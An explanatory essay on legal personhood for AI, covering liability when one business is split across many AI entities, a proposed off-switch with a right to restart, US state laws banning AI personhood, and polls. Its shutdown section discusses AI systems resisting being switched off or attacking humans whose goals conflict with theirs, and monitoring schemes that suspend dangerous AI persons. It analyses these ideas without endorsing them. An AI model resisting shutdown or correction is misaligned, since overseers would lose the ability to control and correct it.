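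The argument for giving AI systems rights to prevent conflict with humans is serious, but it doesn't follow closely from the history of companies. The Dutch East India Company's property rights, for example, were not meant to stop it from attacking the Dutch Republic. The Whanganui settlement is a closer precedent because New Zealand's Parliament used legal personhood to end a long conflict, but both parties to that settlement were human.

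### One business divided into a hundred

*How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for an A-corp's owners, as in an ordinary company, which revives the worry about liability shields. Chesterman fears that engineers and developers would build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it. He prefers strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. If legislators did create companies for AI systems, he would want the usual rules against abuse to apply.

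Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has studied when limited liability for AI entities would still leave people with enough reason to be careful (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). He first argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one activity among many of them. The New York taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* similarly divided his cabs among separate corporations.

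In a hypothetical case, an owner uses AI to control the gas boilers in 100 buildings. Each building has a 1 percent chance per year of an explosion that does $1 million of damage, and the law requires the owner to put in $10,000 of capital per building. The owner can run all the boilers through one company or create a separate company for each building.

| | One company | A hundred companies |
|---|---|---|
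| Total capital | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Most that the victims of a single explosion can collect | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner's average loss per year | About $634,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner's saving from halving the risk | About $240,000 | $5,000 |

A safety system that halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of damage in an average year, so it is worth buying if it costs $100,000. The owner of the single company would buy it because it saves that owner about $240,000, but the owner of the hundred companies would save only $5,000 and would not buy it. The total capital is the same in both cases, so a rule that sets capital for each entity doesn't solve the problem. Larger entities would not help much, because even if the owner put five buildings in each company, the victims of an explosion could collect no more than $50,000.

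Insurance is the usual way to cover scattered accidents. If each of the hundred companies paid $50,000 into a common fund, the fund would hold $5 million. As long as the explosions happened independently, fewer than one year in a thousand would have more than five, so the fund would almost always be able to pay.

Zucca's second point is that many AI entities run on the same model, so their accidents may not be independent. If the separate risks were replaced by a single fault in the model, with a 1 in 250 chance each year of causing explosions in every building at once, the fund would have $5 million to pay for $100 million of damage. Adding more companies that use the same model would not help, because each would add to the damage as well as to the fund.

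Ordinary capital rules can fail to cover this risk. Insurance regulators use a standard that requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years, or all but one year in 200. A disaster expected once in 250 years falls outside that limit. The fund could therefore meet the standard without preparing for such a disaster, and nobody would then have much financial reason to prevent it.

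The developer is in the best position to find such a fault, but Zucca says that under current liability rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make the lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk, partly to give it a reason to lend carefully. Zucca concludes that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the entities using its model cannot pay, and that it should bear the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

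Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law adds together the liabilities of entities under common control and makes developers hold capital against defects in their models. In the boiler example, the first rule would make the owner's full $1 million available to victims again. It would do little about a fault in the model, so the second rule is also necessary.

When a ship ran into a pier, other ships did not become more likely to do the same. This seems the most important economic difference between ships and AI systems. A legislature that copied the rules for ships or companies would be applying to AI rules designed mostly for separate accidents.

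### Switching off a legal person

Critics including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, Suleyman and Harari fear that legal rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon reply that this depends on what kind of legal person the AI is.

Some writers see no conflict in giving an AI system a company's status, because the state can dissolve a company. Dissolution would take away the company's bank account and its ability to rent computers, but it would not stop the software from running on somebody's computers. Officials would still need the power to turn off the machines.

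The harder case is an AI system with the same kind of legal personhood as a human being. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain that the law creates companies and can abolish them, but it only recognises natural persons, whose basic rights do not depend on a legislature's choice. They worry that the law will become incoherent if it treats increasingly humanlike machines as objects. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free. Leaving them money is the least difficult of these, since some American states already allow trusts for pets.

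Choosing this kind of personhood would mean giving up most of the argument from precedent. Alexander and colleagues say that the legal person is an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself, and that a suit against a ship is only a way for a court to reach whoever has an interest in it. The relevant history would instead be the abolition of slavery and the rights of married women, where the claimants were human beings whose interests nobody can doubt today.

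Alexander and Simon suggest several criteria for an AI system to qualify, without insisting on every one:

- the ability to reason and to govern itself
- an identity that lasts over time
- consciousness or the capacity for feeling
- a firm inclination to act morally
- the ability to make and keep promises

They do not think language models meet these criteria, and they do not recommend building a system that would. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway.

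Their answer depends on the difference between a kill-switch, which destroys the system, and an off-switch, which stops it but preserves its state and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that someone can restart it later. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, and argue that a pause does not violate that right. It restricts only the system's liberty, and governments already restrict people's liberty by quarantining them or committing them to hospital. A paused system would not suffer or grow older, so the restriction would be milder than it is for a human. Preserving models also seems affordable. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

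In their scheme, a trusted AI system that is not itself a legal person watches AI persons for signs of danger and immediately suspends any that show them. A board of humans and AI persons then reviews the case. The suspended system can't attend, so a human or AI agent that it chose in advance speaks for it. If the board keeps the system suspended, it must review that decision regularly, because a pause that never ends is the same as deletion. The government might have to justify each extension by showing that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy.

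The comparison with quarantine is fair, and it makes a complete legal bar on shutdown unlikely. But Alexander and Simon go too far in saying that such rights would pose no substantive obstacle to an off-switch. The U.S. Supreme Court requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a state may commit a person to hospital against their will, and evidence about what an AI system intends may be much weaker than that. Judges could also expand the protections over time, as they did for companies that could afford to keep suing. And if each running copy of a model were a separate person, one faulty update could require millions of hearings.

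Officials would also need the system to cooperate. Alexander and Simon argue that a system with a legal guarantee of being restarted would have less reason to resist a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein's model gives reason to doubt this. In it, a right not to be deleted is not credible to AI systems because humans would have to give something up to honour it. A right to be restarted has the same weakness, since a government would have to keep paying to store and study a system that it considers dangerous.

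The two proposals also suit different systems. Salib and Goldstein want rights for AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, because those are the systems that might attack. Alexander and Simon suggest that a system nobody can align with human morality would probably not qualify as a natural person, so its rights would not prevent people from switching it off. Such a system might well resist being switched off, and it would have no promise of a restart to dissuade it.

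## Laws against AI personhood, and what the public thinks

Scholars debate which AI systems might deserve to be legal persons, but four American states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have each passed an exclusion law, a statute declaring that AI cannot be a legal person. The first of these laws had very little to do with AI. Legislators in eight other states have considered bills that would also exclude AI from legal personhood.

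### A tree, an orangutan and a robot brothel

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reconstructs the debate from the committee hearings. Nichols said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it feared that personhood for animals would damage its business. She also thought campaigners were using personhood to keep people from exploiting natural resources. She admitted that nobody was trying this in Idaho, but she wanted to be "proactive".

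Nichols gave her colleagues three examples of the danger: an oak in Georgia that is said to own itself, the orangutan Sandra, and a planned Houston brothel staffed by robots. Only the brothel involved AI. A Canadian company had planned to open it in 2018, but the city banned the business. Nichols said the robots were about to receive workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anybody had proposed this.

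Her first draft was flawed because human beings are animals and a company is arguably an inanimate object. The following week she proposed a new bill that said "nonhuman animals" and stated that nothing in the section "revokes the status of legal person" of any municipality, corporation or other business that Idaho law already treated as one before 1 July 2022.

The date leaves it unclear whether the exception covers companies formed later. It presumably protects every kind of entity that Idaho recognised by that date, since otherwise each company formed in the state afterwards would be in doubt. A new kind of company designed for AI systems could not rely on the exception, but the ban would affect such a company only if a judge decided that the company itself was an AI system or an inanimate object.

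Senator Michelle Stennett asked why corporations could be persons if other non-human things could not. Nichols replied only that the bill would not affect corporations. Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) records that the House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 on 3 March and the Senate passed it by 30 to 5 on 23 March. The governor signed it on 31 March, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and it took effect on 1 July.

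### North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee

Cole Christensen, who sponsored North Dakota's bill, told a committee in January 2023 that he had read one article about nature becoming a legal person and another about AI systems as inventors. His bill at first denied personhood to corporations and government bodies too, though it exempted those that already existed. The testimony in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) is mostly about God-given rights, but Richard Jensen, an electrical engineer, wrote that anyone can copy an AI system and that its maker faces no consequences if there is no person with a bank account to sue. The state's Catholic Conference opposed the bill.

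The Senate then replaced the ban with a definition. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), "person" covers individuals, organisations and government bodies, and "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". Liebman points out that this only defines the word for the state's statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood.

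Utah's law is the strictest of the four. It forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and applies the same rule to ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The Utah Code counts both the courts and the Legislature itself as governmental entities. The Code defines legal personhood to include the rights and duties of companies as well as those of human beings, so Utah's judges cannot give AI even the limited status of a company. The law's sponsor, Walt Brooks, said the idea came from a constituent and that he laughed when he first heard it. He changed his mind after reading about campaigns for rivers and for Happy the elephant.

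Tennessee passed the first exclusion law that covers only AI and machines. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mention candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office, a company that appointed a robot as its chief executive, and teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. The bill as introduced excluded AI from the legal meanings of "person", "life" and "natural person", but the summary of the enacted law on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy mentions only "person". The law firm Orrick gives the law's effective date as 23 April 2026.

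| State | What the law or bill says about AI | Votes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Nobody may grant it personhood | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | "Person" does not include it | House 85–5, Senate 47–0 | Signed in April 2023 |
| Utah | Courts and legislators may not grant or recognise its personhood | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | In force since May 2024 |
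| Tennessee | "Person" does not include it | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | In force since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | It cannot be a person | House 94–2 | Passed the House in March 2026, not enacted |
| Ohio | It is not sentient and cannot be a person, own property or run a company | None | In committee |
| Missouri | It is not sentient and cannot be a person | None | Not enacted |
| Wisconsin | It is not conscious and cannot marry or hold rights | None | Failed |

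In Idaho and Utah, the votes split largely along party lines, with most Democrats opposed. Only two members voted no in the Tennessee House, and only two in the Oklahoma House. Bills about AI alone seem to attract less opposition than bills that also cover rivers and animals, at least in lower houses.

### Bills that deny consciousness

Since 2025, legislators in Kentucky, Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin have considered bills that go beyond legal status and declare that AI systems have no inner life. The most detailed, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" and provides that none shall "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". It would also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

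Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, mainly wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming their software, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes, and make developers liable if a defect caused it. Calling a system "aligned" would be no excuse. A victim could also claim against a parent company that had deliberately given its AI subsidiary too little money to pay for damage. This would help the victims of an owner who split one business among a hundred small companies, but only if they could prove that the owner meant to avoid paying.

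The Ohio House of Representatives' record of *House Bill 469* (2025) lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and none after that. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, spoke for the bill, and TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, spoke against it. The bill will lapse with the two-year session unless the legislature passes it by the end of December 2026.

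Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, called AI a man-made tool that should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In other bills, AI is still an afterthought. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later, a state legislator introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill copied Utah's list of eleven categories, including AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* found the same list in bills from South Carolina and Missouri.

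### What an exclusion law can stop

These laws changed little when they took effect, because no American court had treated AI as a legal person. Their main purpose is to prevent a court from doing so later. If someone asked a Utah judge to rule that an AI trading system owns the money it has earned, the judge would have to refuse, however persuasive the argument. A judge in North Dakota or Tennessee would be bound when reading a statute that uses the word "person", but might have more freedom under judge-made law.

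It is unclear how much even Utah's ban covers. The state lets people leave money in trust for a pet, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, the group that brought the elephant cases, argues that this makes the pet a legal person for that purpose. If a single right is enough for personhood, Utah's ban on animal personhood conflicts with its own law on pet trusts, and a similar fund for an AI system would also be illegal. If personhood requires a larger bundle of rights, as Kurki thinks, pet trusts don't conflict with the ban, and a legislature could also grant AI a few separate protections without violating it.

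The Nonhuman Rights Project sued Utah in January 2025, arguing that legislators had unconstitutionally taken away the courts' power to develop the law and tried to bind every future legislature (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). The state replied that the group had no standing and was asking a judge to make policy (State of Utah, 2025). The trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 on similar grounds, so it did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

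State legislators cannot control federal law either. Congress could create a legal status for AI that applied in Utah, and the federal courts decide who counts as a "person" under the Fourteenth Amendment. American corporations won their constitutional rights mostly in the Supreme Court, and no state could have prevented that by redefining "person" in its own statutes. Nothing suggests that the justices would extend such rights to AI.

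A company run by AI is a much easier way around these laws. For example, an algorithm could manage a limited liability company in Wyoming, under that state's law on decentralised organisations, and the company could sell crop forecasts to a farm in Idaho. Idaho's statute denies personhood to the algorithm, but the company is a separate legal person and can sign the contract, own the payment and sue the farm. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that the exclusion laws do not address companies run by non-persons. Linda Halsey argued in a 2024 article that Liebman cites that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personality of such companies.

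Ohio's bill tries to close this gap by forbidding AI systems to hold office in a company. But a human director could keep the title and follow the software's advice on everything. American courts also usually decide who may run a company under the law of the state where it was formed, so Ohio's rule might not affect a company formed in Wyoming.

If a foreign country made an AI system itself a legal person, the wording of each state's law would matter. Utah forbids its judges to "recognize" such a status, wherever it was granted. Idaho's law says only that AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state", so one could argue that it does not cover a status granted elsewhere. The problem would be harder if another American state granted the status, because states must normally enforce each other's court judgments even when they disagree with them. A Utah court might then have to collect a debt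 for an AI system that had won its case in a state that allowed it to sue.

An ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature, whatever Utah's law says about the Legislature. A future majority could repeal the ban or pass a newer law that overrides it. The laws are therefore less permanent than both sides sometimes suggest, though legislators rarely revisit old statutes unless someone presses them to.

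### Are the laws premature?

One of the sponsors' two main reasons is religious. Claggett relies on the doctrine that only human beings are made in God's image, and told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak. Mark Pody, Tennessee's Senate sponsor, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people, and asks why the potential to become a person should count for an embryo but not for AI. Someone who thinks personhood comes from being human would not find it inconsistent to treat the two differently.

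The other reason is responsibility. The sponsors are right to worry that companies would use AI persons to avoid paying for harm, a fear many scholars share. But denying AI personhood does not by itself make anyone else liable. Under present law, the defence that "the AI did it" already tends to fail, as it did for Air Canada. The parts of Ohio's bill that deal with owners, developers and underfunded subsidiaries would do more for victims than its statement that AI is not conscious. It is also unclear how changing a legal definition would protect teenagers from chatbots.

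In September 2026 the online magazine AI Frontiers published the fullest case for waiting before ruling out AI personhood. The article accepts that today's language models should probably not be legal persons. But it argues that a limited status might one day help to hold advanced AI agents to account, and that a general ban removes this option before anyone has studied it. It argues instead for narrow laws against particular dangers, such as AI systems voting or marrying. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, complains in The Regulatory Review that no exclusion law has an expiry date or a procedure for considering new evidence. He suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it.

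Rost's suggestion seems sensible because the sponsors would give up almost nothing, since the ban would still apply today. His historical comparison is less convincing because it involves a law about an agency's budget, and the exclusion laws do not affect anyone's funding. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using its money to promote gun control, and funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent even though the law did not forbid the research.

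The objection is strongest against the declarations about consciousness, because a legislature can decide who may own property but cannot make a system conscious or unconscious by voting. Judges often refuse to recognise animals as persons, saying that legislators should decide. Liebman thinks the Idaho and Utah debates were too poorly informed to deserve such deference.

### Campaigners, chatbot users and AI companies

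The organised campaign for AI rights is small. The United Foundation for AI Rights grew out of conversations between Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, and a chatbot called Maya. When The Guardian profiled the foundation in August 2025, three humans and seven AI systems led it. It maintains that some AI systems might be conscious, but not that all are.

Many more people have protested when companies retired chatbots they liked. In August 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users found warmer than its successor. Their complaints led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Most of the protesters seem to have wanted to keep a companion or a useful product. OpenAI could have satisfied them by leaving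 the model running, so they had little reason to ask for a change in its legal status.

AI companies would be stronger allies. Anthropic has done the most visible work on model welfare, the question of whether an AI system's own interests deserve consideration. It hired a researcher to work on this in 2024, and in August 2025 it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported finding structures inside the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show the model feels anything. None of these steps gives Claude a legal right, and Anthropic still owns it. Some critics suspect that talk of AI consciousness helps companies deflect regulation.

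Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI opposes even this much. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he predicted that developers could soon build systems that merely seem conscious, and that many users would then demand rights and even citizenship for them. He called work on model welfare premature and dangerous because he thought it would encourage delusions and distract people from humans and animals. Unlike the state legislators, he proposes that companies stop designing AI systems that claim to have feelings. This would address the attachments that worried Tennessee's sponsors more directly, but companies would have to give up a feature that keeps customers talking to their AI systems.

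Pope Leo XIV is probably the best-known opponent of AI personhood. Catholic World News (2026) reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His argument is closer to Claggett's argument about blame than to the one about God's image, and people who do not share the Pope's religion can accept it.

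### Polls and expert surveys

Most Americans appear to agree with the opponents of AI personhood. In a June 2026 US poll, 77 percent favoured keeping AI as a tool under human control, and 11 percent favoured eventually giving it rights.

An earlier survey found much more support, but for the rights of sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. The Sentience Institute, which has promoted legal status for AI, surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. The gap between 11 and 38 percent does not show that support has fallen, because a person can think of AI as a tool today and still want to protect a machine that could suffer. In the same survey, 69 percent wanted to ban the development of sentient AI.

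Experts are unsure whether AI systems will have subjective experience. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults in May 2024, asking how likely such systems were to exist by certain dates. For 2034, the median answer was 25 percent among the researchers and 30 percent among the public. The Regulatory Review gives "25 to 30 percent" as the researchers' estimate, which seems to combine the two groups' medians. For 2100, the medians were 70 percent among the researchers and 60 percent among the public. In both groups, more people supported than opposed welfare protections for such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

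Philosophers were also divided in a large international survey in 2020. About 39 percent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and about 27 percent rejected or leaned against it. Only about 3 percent took the same view of the systems that existed then.

These figures support the critics of the consciousness declarations more strongly than they support AI personhood. A one in four chance is too high for a legislature to declare the question settled, but someone can believe that an AI system might have experiences without believing that it should be able to own property or sue.

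Opinion may change as people use AI more. In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds gave a score above 1, though this is a generous measure because it includes scores as low as 2. Frequent users gave higher scores, but people already inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may use it more often.
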